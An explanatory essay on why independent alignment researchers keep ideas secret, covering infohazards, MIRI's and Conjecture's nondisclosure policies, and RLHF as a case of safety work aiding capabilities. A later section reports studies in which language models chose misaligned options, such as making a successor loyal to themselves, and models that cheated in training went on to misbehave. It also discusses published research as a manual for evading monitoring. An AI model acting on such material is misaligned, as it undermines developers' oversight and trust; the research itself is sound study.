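# Secrecy and priority claims in independent alignment research

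## How do ideas circulate among independent alignment researchers?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, a 2026 announcement from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the goal as AI that does what people mean it to do, causes no damage along the way and stays under the control of the people who run it. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, whatever their aims. A capabilities researcher has succeeded if, for example, a new model solves more mathematics problems than the last one, whether or not anyone can trust it.

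According to Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), most AI researchers show what a system can do and report its average performance, while alignment researchers have to show what a system will not do, even in the worst case or when someone is trying to make it misbehave. A 99.9% success rate would please most engineers, but it may not be enough for alignment because the remaining 0.1% might include a catastrophe.

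One piece of work can belong to both fields. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who hold one of the institute's grants, study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a training run will reach. The Stanford project tests an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might help developers predict the outcome of training and steer it towards safer models. It will also test whether a change to the model's architecture makes training faster and improves performance, which would be useful even to a company with no interest in alignment.

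### Who the independent researchers are

Independent alignment researchers work without a post at a university, institute or AI company. Some live on grants and some have no funding. Funders often use "independent" more loosely. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced $7.5 million for outside work and used the word to mean outside the companies that build the most advanced models, so a Stanford professor qualifies. The money went to the Alignment Project, which awarded the optimiser grant. The programme has a total of £27 million and chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications. The three projects that UK AISI describes at length belong to a non-profit and to professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford, so the programme's size is a poor guide to what a person working alone can expect.

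Nobody seems to know how many independent alignment researchers there are. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people work full time on technical AI safety, which includes alignment, up from about 300 in 2022. McAleese listed organisations and estimated each one's staff from its website, LinkedIn and published output. The list includes a few one-person entries, but this method would miss most people who don't belong to an organisation.

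Independent alignment researchers tend to get small, short-term grants. *Funding*, a 2026 directory of funders, includes two that suit individuals: the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that takes applications all year, and Manifund, a platform where selected individuals each have a pool of money to give away. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, reporting for the Long-Term Future Fund, counted 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000, though not every grant was for AI work. Fifty-two grantees asked the fund to leave them out of its public reports, though their reasons may have nothing to do with keeping ideas secret. Grants listed by Manifund from 2025 and 2026 range from about $5,000 to $100,000, and many went to small organisations.

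Fellowships are another way into the field. The best known is MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors and had about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places in summer 2026.

Individual accounts of independent research vary a great deal. In an early guide, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, one researcher reported earning about $90,000 a year from grant applications that took a day each to write. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes a four-year attempt to enter the field, with nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020, and calls funding the main requirement because it makes everything else possible. When a grant ends, a researcher has to fall back on savings or another job. The next grant depends partly on having something to show, so publishing directly affects a researcher's income.

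### From private document to published paper

Ideas travel through the field by several routes. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 paper by Ahmed and colleagues, covers web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A technical idea usually moves from a private document to a forum post, then to a preprint, and sometimes to a conference or journal, though many ideas stop partway.

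In the private stage, ideas circulate in a Google Doc or a group chat. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, a 2022 post by a researcher writing as porby, describes this as an informal network that is hard to enlarge safely. The author gets candid comments from a few people and risks little embarrassment if the idea turns out to be wrong, but gets no public date or citations. If a stranger publishes the same idea a month later, the author's only evidence of having had it first is friends' memories and a file history.

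Sharing ideas privately also works best for people who already have contacts in the field. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that dealing with someone familiar is "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger from the internet. In a comment on porby's post, a beginner a few days into the field asked for feedback to avoid useless directions, but did not know whom to trust with potentially harmful ideas. Trusted readers also change jobs. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three former fellows who classed their work as AI capabilities, including two at the AI company Anthropic who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model.

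Researchers then usually post their ideas on LessWrong, a discussion site of the rationalist community where many alignment researchers gather, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. According to the EA Forum, a related discussion site, the Alignment Forum officially launched on 29 October 2018 and grew out of an older forum from about 2015. Its founders wanted one place where established researchers could discuss new ideas and newcomers could join in. But applicants must first earn members' trust, typically through good posts on LessWrong, and according to Transformer the moderators do not consider a job in alignment sufficient.

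A forum post immediately gives its author a publicly dated record of an idea, and often brings detailed comments quickly. Replying to David Krueger's 2023 post *Publish or perish*, one enthusiast who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". But academics seldom cite forum posts, and many never see them. The literature review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) covers only peer-reviewed research, so it leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum even though it calls them central platforms for parts of the field. Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, has also warned that some of LessWrong's odder claims lead established researchers to dismiss the people who post there.

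A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review, usually on the repository arXiv. Some first-time authors need an established author to vouch for them, and turning a forum post into something that looks like a paper can take dozens of hours. A preprint gives its author a dated record that other scientists recognise, and it appears in academic search engines, where it can build up citations. Authors get less feedback than on a forum because arXiv has no comment section.

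*How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) traced computer science preprints posted between 2008 and 2017 and found that 66% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue under the same title and another 11% under a different title. The published preprints were more likely than the rest to have several authors, long reference lists and available source code. These are correlations, but a paper by someone working alone lacks at least the first of these features.

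Conferences and journals, including a new journal for alignment research, also provide written criticism from reviewers and a credential that outsiders understand. Many alignment researchers think publication takes too long. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Krueger lists other reasons that non-academic researchers give for staying away, including that they don't know how to write a machine-learning paper or that they already work with everyone they want to talk to.

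Even a published paper may get little outside checking. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample was tiny and only one person coded it, and Navaie calculates that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

Independent researchers can publish without asking anyone. At OpenAI, a former employee told the publication Transformer, an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers and blog posts before release. But a researcher working alone also has nobody to help decide whether to publish an idea that looks risky or valuable.

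### Priority

Priority is recognition as the first to make a discovery. Scientists have quarrelled over it for centuries. Isaac Newton worked out calculus in the 1660s but kept most of it to himself. Gottfried Leibniz published his own version in 1684, and a long dispute over credit followed.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the standard account of priority disputes in 1957. An inventor can patent a machine and charge people to use it, but once a scientist publishes a theorem or a measurement, anyone may build on it without paying or asking permission. The scientist keeps only the acknowledgement that the result was theirs, which comes in forms such as grants, prizes and laws named after their discoverers. *Incentives in Science* (Stein, 2024) quotes Merton as writing that "property rights in science become whittled down to just this one". On his account, a scientist who loses the credit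 therefore loses the only property right they had in the discovery.

Merton also described a norm of free sharing among scientists, with secrecy as its opposite. Rewarding priority both supports and undermines that norm. Scientists must eventually publish a result to get credit for it, but until the paper is ready, anyone who hears the idea might finish it first. Stein accordingly lists greater secrecy and less collaboration among the possible effects of competition for credit.

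### Information hazards

Alignment researchers' usual term for ideas that are dangerous to spread is "infohazard", short for the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "information hazard". In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or "enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes false information, however harmful. Bostrom's term refers to the risk, but alignment researchers generally use "infohazard" to mean the information itself, above all ideas that could speed up dangerous AI.

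Some of Bostrom's subtypes of information hazard fit AI research closely. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. With an idea hazard, a general idea, such as using nuclear fission for a bomb, may be enough for a developer who can work out the rest. An AI company with skilled engineers and many chips can do that, so leaving the code out of a post may not make it safe. An attention hazard arises when pointing to already published facts makes matters worse. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* describes an imaginary researcher with this problem. The risky parts of the project are public, but they are in an obscure subfield that most capabilities researchers have probably never read.

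The definition is broad, since a great deal of true information *may* cause harm. Bostrom set out to catalogue the ways this can happen, without estimating how common or serious they are or weighing them against the benefits of openness. Calling an idea an infohazard gives a reason for caution, but it does not settle whether to publish it.

### Three motives for withholding

Alignment researchers discuss fear of harm more openly than any other motive for secrecy. *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (Leake, 2024) takes close to the most extreme version of this position, arguing that ideas about AI should be shared only in private between trusted alignment researchers. Most people who worry about harm are concerned with a narrower class of results.

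Merton writes about researchers who fear losing credit. They expect to publish and want to avoid being scooped, which means that someone else working on the same result publishes first.

The third motive is ownership. Bostrom's catalogue also includes the intellectual property hazard, in which a firm risks losing its position because another firm obtains its knowledge. A lone researcher may similarly fear that a company will build their idea into a product and pay them nothing. This concern is separate from credit, since the company might cite the researcher properly and still keep all the money.

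A researcher can easily have three reasons to keep a result private at once. Ines, a hypothetical researcher with two months left on a $30,000 grant, finds a way of choosing training examples that makes a small language model follow instructions much more reliably and cuts the cost of training by a third. She worries that large companies would use the saving to build stronger models sooner. She also worries that a team with a hundred times her computing power could repeat her experiments in a week and publish the better-known paper just as her next grant application is due. She has also begun to wonder whether the method is worth money.

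Ines has reason to tell almost nobody about her idea, perhaps permanently, because she fears it could do harm, but she also wants credit, which is a reason to post a preprint this month. If she wants to be paid, the most likely buyers are the companies she is afraid of helping. For now, all three concerns lead her to say nothing, so a friend who notices her silence cannot tell which one explains it, and Ines may not be sure herself.

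## Why would someone keep an AI safety idea secret, and does the argument hold?

Ines worries that her method would help large companies build stronger models sooner. Many alignment researchers have had the same worry about their own work. The argument behind this worry has three premises.

One premise is that researchers must solve alignment before anyone builds very powerful AI, because a serious mistake after that point might be impossible to correct. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) models this with two quantities. A developer's capability frontier is the most capable system it has built or released so far, and its safety range is the highest level of capability it could build or release safely. Capabilities research raises the frontier, and alignment research raises the safety range. The developer is safe only while the safety range stays above the frontier.

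Another premise is that many insights serve both fields, as the Stanford work on optimisers might.

The remaining premise is that capabilities research is much larger than alignment research. An old estimate in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* was 100,000 capabilities researchers to 300 alignment researchers. McAleese's later count of about 600 people in technical AI safety would still leave a very large gap. Computing power is probably unequal too. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a company that devotes 50% of its computing power to capabilities research and 5% to safety research, though this split is an assumption.

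If all three premises are true, an insight useful to everyone will reach far more people who want to make AI more powerful than people who want to make it safe. Publishing it might shorten the time until powerful AI by more than it shortens the remaining work on alignment.

### Weighing one idea

The argument comes down to an inequality. Publishing an idea does more good than harm if

*A* × (1 − *p*) > *C* × (1 − *q*)

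Here *A* is the value of the time that publication would save alignment researchers, and *C* is the harm from the time it would save capabilities researchers. Both are discounted because researchers might soon have the idea anyway, with probability *p* for alignment researchers and *q* for capabilities researchers. If all that matters is whether alignment is finished before powerful AI arrives, *A* and *C* can both be counted in days.

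Suppose Ines guesses that her method would save alignment researchers 10 days and bring powerful AI 20 days closer. She thinks alignment researchers and AI developers each have a 10% chance of finding it soon without her. Publishing would then save alignment researchers an expected 9 days but bring powerful AI an expected 18 days closer, so she should keep the method secret.

Then she learns that several companies are already trying to cut training costs in much the same way, and she raises *q* to 80%. She expects the companies to keep the method secret, so *p* stays at 10%. Publishing now gains 9 days and loses 4, so she should post the paper, even though her method hasn't changed. If she expected the companies to publish, *p* would also rise to 80%. Publishing would then gain 2 days and lose 4, so she should again stay silent, though very little would be at stake.

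There is no established way to measure any of these four quantities, and a researcher who is already anxious about publishing or eager to do it can easily pick numbers to match. The inequality is still useful for locating disagreements, and much of the debate about real cases is about *q*.

People also disagree about how bad it is for powerful AI to arrive a little sooner. *Against racing to AGI* points out that faster development leaves less time to use each generation of AI for safety research. But slowing down also adds risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* separates the risk that comes with each step up in capability from the risk that builds up each month a model is in use, as people get more chances to misuse it and it gets more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Slower research involves the same steps, so the risk from those steps stays the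 same, but the monthly risk has longer to build up.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models a related case, a fund that pays for alignment research. In the model, ρ measures how closely the funded work is correlated with capabilities. When ρ = 0, the fund does not advance capabilities. As ρ rises, the fund speeds up capabilities more, and above a critical value it does more harm than good. That critical value is higher when powerful AI is far off and lower when a lot of alignment work remains. The model does not show how large ρ is for real alignment research, but it does show that a piece of work can help capabilities somewhat and still do more good than harm.

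### MIRI's closed doors

Ines knows what her method does, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, was worried about ideas whose uses nobody could foresee. In a 2018 post bylined Nate Soares, it announced that most of its research would become "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

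MIRI called its goal deconfusion, which means being able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. Soares gave the example that even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today can learn the concepts that Georg Cantor and others later worked out. MIRI wanted similar clarity about concepts like "optimisation", so that people could one day build powerful AI on principles they understood.

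Soares used two analogies to explain why it was hard to decide whether to publish such work. One was interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with upper and lower bounds. Given a number between 3.9 and 4.1, it returns a square root between 1.974 and 2.025. This guarantees that the error is no larger than the user thinks, but it doesn't make a computer any faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible, because they would make AI more trustworthy without making it more powerful.

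Probability theory was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though it cannot itself recognise a cat in a photograph, and a programmer can build a system that does so without thinking about probability much. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, publishing them might open a new route to powerful AI many years later. MIRI thought either outcome was plausible and didn't expect to be able to tell in advance which it would be, so it favoured "potentially very long delays" before publishing.

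This reasoning depends on having enough time for theory to turn into technology. Soares acknowledged that the danger mattered less if powerful AI was close, because companies would then build it with the methods they already had. In the fund model, by contrast, leakage is *more* dangerous when powerful AI is close. The two views differ because they concern different kinds of help. A deep theoretical idea may need a decade to become useful to a company, whereas a trick like Ines's can be used within a week.

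MIRI also had a psychological reason for secrecy. Soares reported that researchers shied away from ideas when they hadn't yet worked out whether those ideas could help capabilities, and that the ideas they avoided might include most of the deep ones. MIRI tried retreats and designated rooms where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long and irritating process, so researchers could have an idea first and worry about its safety later. Researchers said that they thought more freely there and brainstormed more widely.

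Some of MIRI's reasons for secrecy had little to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and Soares doubted that many people wanted them. For example, machine-learning engineers were not using logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, and Soares didn't think they should be. MIRI also expected secrecy to make hiring, fundraising and getting outside feedback substantially harder.

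The closed-room claim is believable, but it rests on what MIRI's own researchers told each other, with no comparison group. It also describes people who could speak freely with several colleagues who understood the work. An independent researcher who adopts the same policy usually has no such colleagues.

### Leake's appeal and the replies to it

MIRI made its policy for its own unusually theoretical work. In a 2024 post, Tamsin Leake asked everyone to stop publishing ideas about AI, including the practical research that people routinely post on LessWrong. Leake called nearly all such ideas potentially "exfohazardous", a forum term for information that harms others if it spreads.

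Leake thought that very little research helps only alignment. A method that makes AI more understandable or more helpful will help anyone who has the AI, and most of those people are not working on alignment. Alignment also requires more sequential work than capabilities does, so Leake considered extra time more valuable to it than extra ideas. Leake therefore thought that a post should have to help alignment *more* than capabilities, and that almost nothing meets this standard.

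Leake also dismissed some common excuses for publishing, arguing that drawing attention to an idea can be harmful even if it is already public, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard, and that even a small push in the wrong direction makes things worse. Leake admitted that there was no good system for sharing such work privately, and suggested that researchers keep it to themselves or, if they found that too difficult, stop thinking about AI and do something else. In the comments, Leake was milder, explaining that the aim was to make people weigh the decision and exempting several areas of theory, such as work on what goals an AI should have.

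Several alignment researchers disagreed, and their strongest objection was that few ideas help capabilities. One pointed out that most machine-learning papers don't advance the field, even though the researchers are trying to. Another said that people outside the leading companies often can't see where the frontier is, so they overestimate how new their ideas are. If they are then too frightened to test an idea, they may go on believing it is dangerous and keeping it secret when a quick test would have shown that it doesn't work.

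Critics also argued that people ignore unproven ideas. A busy engineer sees hundreds of clever suggestions and has no time to try them all, so knowledge of which ones work is scarce. A tested result provides that knowledge, unlike a vague proposal on a forum. One critic made an explicit exception for easy tricks that improve training and that the author has checked in small or medium-sized experiments. Ines has that kind of result, so even some of Leake's opponents would tell her to think twice before publishing it.

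The "nobody cares" defence relies on obscurity, which gives no protection against a rare pioneer who already knows which piece is missing and will dig through obscure posts to find it. Some alignment researchers worry more about this person than about the average engineer. Relying on obscurity is also awkward for a researcher, because work that nobody notices can't do much for alignment either.

A further objection is that the imbalance in Leake's numbers, which seemed to be a reason for secrecy, is a reason against it. Suppose there are ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher and that they are equally good. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, progress there would speed up by only about 10%, so whatever they contribute by accident must be much less. But if they all stopped publishing, safety research might run at half its speed. If both fields expected to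 need five more years, a 1% boost to capabilities would bring that field's finish forward by about 18 days, while halving the speed of safety research would delay its finish by five years.

This calculation works only if safety researchers are no better than anyone else at advancing capabilities by accident. Another commenter thought they sometimes are better, and gave training from human feedback as the example. The figure of one half is also only an illustration. Still, the calculation makes it harder to argue that the whole field should keep quiet, since that argument requires accidental help to have a remarkably large effect.

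The last objection is that secrecy makes people think badly. One commenter wrote that a civilisation's best people can't do their best thinking "under the conditions of paranoid secrecy". The commenters were worried about people who become afraid to discuss, or even think about, anything related to capabilities. MIRI's researchers felt free under secrecy because they could discuss everything with one another, so their experience is compatible with this objection.

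Alignment researchers may also need criticism more than most researchers do. A capabilities researcher can change a model and see whether it predicts text better. Many alignment questions have no comparable test, so an author can be wrong for years without finding out. Navaie wants the field to treat safety claims as conjectures that have to survive severe attempts to refute them, and an idea that its author has shown to nobody hasn't faced any.

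### Has safety research sped up capabilities?

The best-known test case for the premise that alignment work helps capabilities is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then train the first to give answers that the second scores highly.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. Many researchers then thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. Christiano wanted to show that it could work, so that people could move on to the harder cases where human judgement fails, such as when an AI's answer is too complicated for anyone to check.

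The method proved very useful to companies. In early 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a language model trained with RLHF. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a note written soon afterwards, recommended the model even to people who cared only about capabilities, because it performed as well as one about 100 times its size. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, also used RLHF.

*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defends the decision to develop RLHF. Its comments contain one of the few attempts to put numbers on a real case. A critic estimated that ChatGPT had attracted about $10 billion in extra AI investment, and attributed most of this to RLHF because it was the only substantial difference from GPT-3. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved, that a free and convenient chat window mattered more, and that OpenAI could have got much the same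 result by training on examples of good conversations.

Christiano and the critic disagreed less once they had agreed on what counted as investment. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought very powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed eight to sixteen. The critic had credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought very powerful AI forward by a few days.

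The critic later brought up Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had become notorious for hostile replies. It had apparently been built without RLHF, so perhaps RLHF made a chatbot fit to sell. Others thought Microsoft had trained it badly. Nobody in the discussion could settle this. The estimates of weeks are also guesses, made by well-informed people in a comment thread.

Most of the disagreement is about *q*. Christiano believed that companies would have developed RLHF as soon as it mattered to them commercially, so alignment researchers had gained several years of use with little harm. On that view, researchers would eventually have got the method from the companies anyway, which also reduces the benefit, but they would have got it later. If a company would have invented it in 2021, having it in 2017 was useful to people who wanted to study its failures, and not very useful to a company that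 had no product to put it in.

One participant in the same discussion thought that RLHF was the wrong thing to argue about, and that the stronger case for harm was that people motivated by safety had helped train large language models at all. *What just happened?*, an essay on the field's recent history, makes a broader complaint that people inside AI companies justified their work by comparing it with imagined worlds in which nobody did it, until the boundary between alignment and capabilities research gradually disappeared. If these critics are right, skilled people did more for capabilities by taking jobs than by publishing ideas, and keeping ideas secret would not have prevented that.

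The other much-discussed case comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early on, an induction head helps the model predict "Lovelace" after a later "Ada". In December 2022 a paper on a new model design called H3 cited this work as the inspiration for part of its analysis. The paper on a later design, Hyena, also acknowledged it.

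H3 was meant to process long texts with less computation. In a standard language model, doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation needed for one central operation, called attention. With H3, the computation only slightly more than doubles. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about the two designs, treated them as the first concrete proof of a previously theoretical danger. Its author doubted, however, that either would shorten the time to powerful AI by much.

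Someone replied to the post that several earlier papers had also credited interpretability, and that none of the resulting designs had made it into the best models. Since then, Mamba, a later design from the same family as H3, has gone into commercial models, usually combined with attention. It is unclear how much Mamba owes to induction heads, and a grateful citation doesn't show that the authors would have failed without the cited work.

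Another commenter pointed out that interpretability had done just as little for alignment. At the time, it had led to only a few alignment techniques, and many more papers had tried to use it to improve performance. A small *C* is therefore no argument for publishing if *A* is also small. But someone else in the thread noted that a new idea may be worth more to the field that has fewer. If engineers already know many ways to improve a model, one more may hardly help them, while a single workable approach to alignment could be worth a great deal.

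All of these cases are from 2023 or earlier. At least one more recent safety technique showed no sign of improving capabilities. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) made models behave better by adding certain documents to their training data. The models' average score on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by two to four percentage points, though some of the drop may be chance because the researchers trained each version only once.

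Recent papers also raise a different concern, that a technique that makes AI obey its developers more exactly will work for bad developers too. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats the size of this danger as an open empirical question and suggests that alignment papers include a short assessment of how someone might abuse the method. A position paper, *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), warns about the same problem but rejects stopping alignment research, because badly aligned systems already hurt people and more autonomous ones could do much more harm. The inequality in days doesn't capture this concern, because neither paper is about speed. A researcher worried about misuse would have to add a separate term for it to the right-hand side.

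On this evidence, the argument for secrecy is strongest for a tested, cheap technique that companies could adopt at once and probably wouldn't discover soon on their own. It is weak for the untested conceptual ideas that many independent researchers have. RLHF shows that alignment work can have large commercial effects, but it came from a well-funded team at OpenAI that had spent years making it work. The public record contains no comparable case from someone working alone, although an idea successfully kept secret wouldn't appear there.

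### When the reader is an AI

The dangerous reader could also be an AI, because language models learn from enormous collections of web pages, which can include alignment research. *Is Open Alignment Research Creating an Infohazard?*, a short forum post, expresses the fear that published alignment research adds up to an "adversarial manual" for a misaligned AI trying to avoid detection. Publishing somewhere obscure doesn't help, because a model can be trained on posts that no human has opened in years.

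One concern is that a model might learn how people test and monitor it. Another is that it might learn what sort of character an AI is supposed to be. If most of the AIs in its training data lie and grab power, a model that is told it is an AI might do the same. Researchers call this effect self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled study of the second concern. They trained several language models from scratch on about 500 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word) and varied only what the text said about AI. One version of the text was the ordinary mixture. Another was filtered with a list of key terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000. Two more added millions of artificial documents to the ordinary mixture, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly in one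 version and well in the other.

They then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The artificial documents had described situations similar to those in the main set of questions. The researchers also used a second set, for which they had written no documents, to see whether the effects would spread.

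| Training text | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Writing about AI clearly affected the models. Stories of good behaviour had a very large effect, while extra stories of bad behaviour had only a modest one, which disappeared on the held-back questions. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing the whole subject. For an alignment researcher worried about this problem, writing about AIs that resist temptation looks more useful than saying nothing.

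The difference partly survived the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples still chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on bad examples did better than the ordinary one after this later training. The harm persisted in some versions that were given the bad examples only near the end of their early training, and the researchers don't have a clear explanation for the pattern.

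These models were small by current standards, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. The filter also removed news, fiction and general discussion of AI along with technical research, so the study can't show how much of the effect comes from alignment researchers. One person's contribution is bound to be tiny, because the artificial documents in each of the main versions came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly two million posts of 2,000 words.

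Work at Anthropic suggests that text can also change how one bad habit in a model leads to others. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in other ways. Standard safety training made them behave well in ordinary chat, but not when they carried out tasks on their own. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and being bad in general. Tice and colleagues tried to prevent a similar spread with their stories of well-behaved AIs, but it didn't work.

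These experiments don't test the "manual" concern, that a model will learn useful facts about how people monitor it. Learning these facts might take far fewer documents than shaping a model's character, since a fact may need to appear only a few times. Some researchers give this danger little weight, because an AI capable of seriously threatening people could work out such facts for itself, and because they want future models to know the alignment literature well enough to contribute to it. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers might still filter detailed discussions of some monitoring techniques out of the training data. People could then read and criticise that research, but the researchers who wrote it would be relying on AI companies to filter it.

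## How do researchers decide what to share, and with whom?

A researcher who accepts that some ideas are too risky to publish still has to decide which ones, and who may hear about them. MIRI's 2018 policy was to keep results inside the organisation by default. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) goes further and sets out a procedure for deciding.

### Conjecture's rules

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London as a for-profit alignment company backed by venture capital. Leahy and Black had earlier helped start EleutherAI, an open collective that built and released language models. Leahy wrote that such an open group had few ways to contain a risky discovery. Conjecture planned to keep its work internal by default and share it only deliberately, because nobody can take back an idea once it has spread.

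Conjecture's policy covers only information that could speed up the arrival of very powerful AI. Examples include code or theory that makes training faster, and the news that Conjecture is interested in a publicly known training technique, which is an attention hazard.

At the start of a project, its leader and an "infohazard coordinator" discuss what the work covers, what already exists in writing, who knows about it and who ought to know. They then give the project a disclosure level. The coordinator was Leahy, with three named colleagues next in line.

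| Level | Who may know | Who must agree before it moves to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Everyone on the project, and the coordinator |
| Private | Members of specified groups, such as another alignment organisation | Everyone on the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Not applicable, since release is permanent |

Any staff member can ask for a new project to be secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse. Each secret project has an access document, which names everyone who knows about the project and lists any facts they have agreed to share more widely. To add somebody, a member first talks to the project leader, then tells everyone on the list and gives them a chance to object. If anybody objects, the coordinator decides. The coordinator can also refuse when nobody objects, but should do so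 only because of something the others don't know.

If Ines had worked at Conjecture, her cheaper training method would almost certainly have started as a secret. To publish it, she would first have had to persuade Leahy and all her colleagues on the project to reclassify it as private, and then persuade the same colleagues and most of a panel of outside advisers to make it public. The company was still recruiting that panel when it published the policy, and was considering Christiano and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others.

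The company would fire anyone who leaked a secret on purpose, however senior they were. It promised to be lenient about honest mistakes so that people would report them quickly. It told staff to share secrets by word of mouth where possible, partly because Google Docs keeps deleted text in its editing history. It also advised them not to tell romantic partners, since everyone on a project would then have to worry about everyone else's partner.

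Conjecture used simple arithmetic to argue for short lists of people who know a secret. If each person keeps every secret with probability *r*, and one person's lapse doesn't make another's more likely, then *n* people all keep them with probability *r*ⁿ. For 30 people, that is 74% if *r* is 99%, 21% if *r* is 95% and 4% if *r* is 90%. For five people, the figures are 95%, 77% and 59%. Lapses are probably somewhat correlated among colleagues who share an office and a habit of discretion, so the true figures for 30 people may be higher.

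The company knew that secrecy would hurt its research. The policy describes 99% of ideas as "brain food", useful only because they stimulate other people's thinking. One reader on LessWrong worried that a busy coordinator would hold up every project, and imagined work finishing two months late because the team couldn't get a decision on whom to consult. Another pointed out that if release requires unanimous agreement, a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it.

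A more basic complaint was that the document explains how to handle a hazardous idea but hardly how to recognise one. All five of its examples concern faster training. For less obvious ideas, staff had to rely on the judgement of the project leader and the coordinator, so the procedure mostly determines who guesses whether an idea is hazardous.

The policy also affected people outside the company. In one of its practice scenarios, an employee meets someone with an exciting idea related to a secret project. The employee is allowed to find out how far the other person has got, but not to discuss the project or any related ideas. An independent researcher in that conversation could give away an idea without learning that a funded team was already working on it. Employees were supposed to admit that they were following a secrecy policy if someone asked directly, so the researcher might have learned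 that much by asking.

By November 2022 the policy was binding on all staff, according to Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022). Many people had praised it, but no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately. The retrospective gives no figures for leaks, delays or disputes, so outsiders can't tell how well the rules worked. Conjecture could hardly have published full figures, because it wanted to hide even the number of secret projects.

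In February 2023, Conjecture turned to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI systems with predictable limits, and in December 2024 it published a roadmap for what it called cognitive software. In March 2026, Leahy announced that the company was winding down and moved to ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns about the risk of human extinction from AI. The rules are still on Conjecture's website as its *Information Hazard Policy*.

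### When someone else thinks an idea is dangerous

Conjecture could dismiss an employee who broke its rules, but independent researchers have no such power over one another and have to rely on shared norms. A proposal on the Alignment Forum addresses the common problem of whether you may repeat an idea a colleague told you if they consider it hazardous but you think it is wrong, or so trivial that everyone already knows it. You might, for example, want to write a post explaining why the idea doesn't matter.

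One proposed rule is that researchers may not repeat an idea they were told in confidence, even if it seems harmless to them. Alignment researchers disagree so deeply about how AI could go wrong that almost everyone's theory looks ridiculous to somebody, and nobody knows whose theory is closest to the truth. If they all repeat whatever seems harmless to them, the dangerous ideas will get out with the rest. Or people will confide only in those who already agree with them, and lose the criticism they most need.

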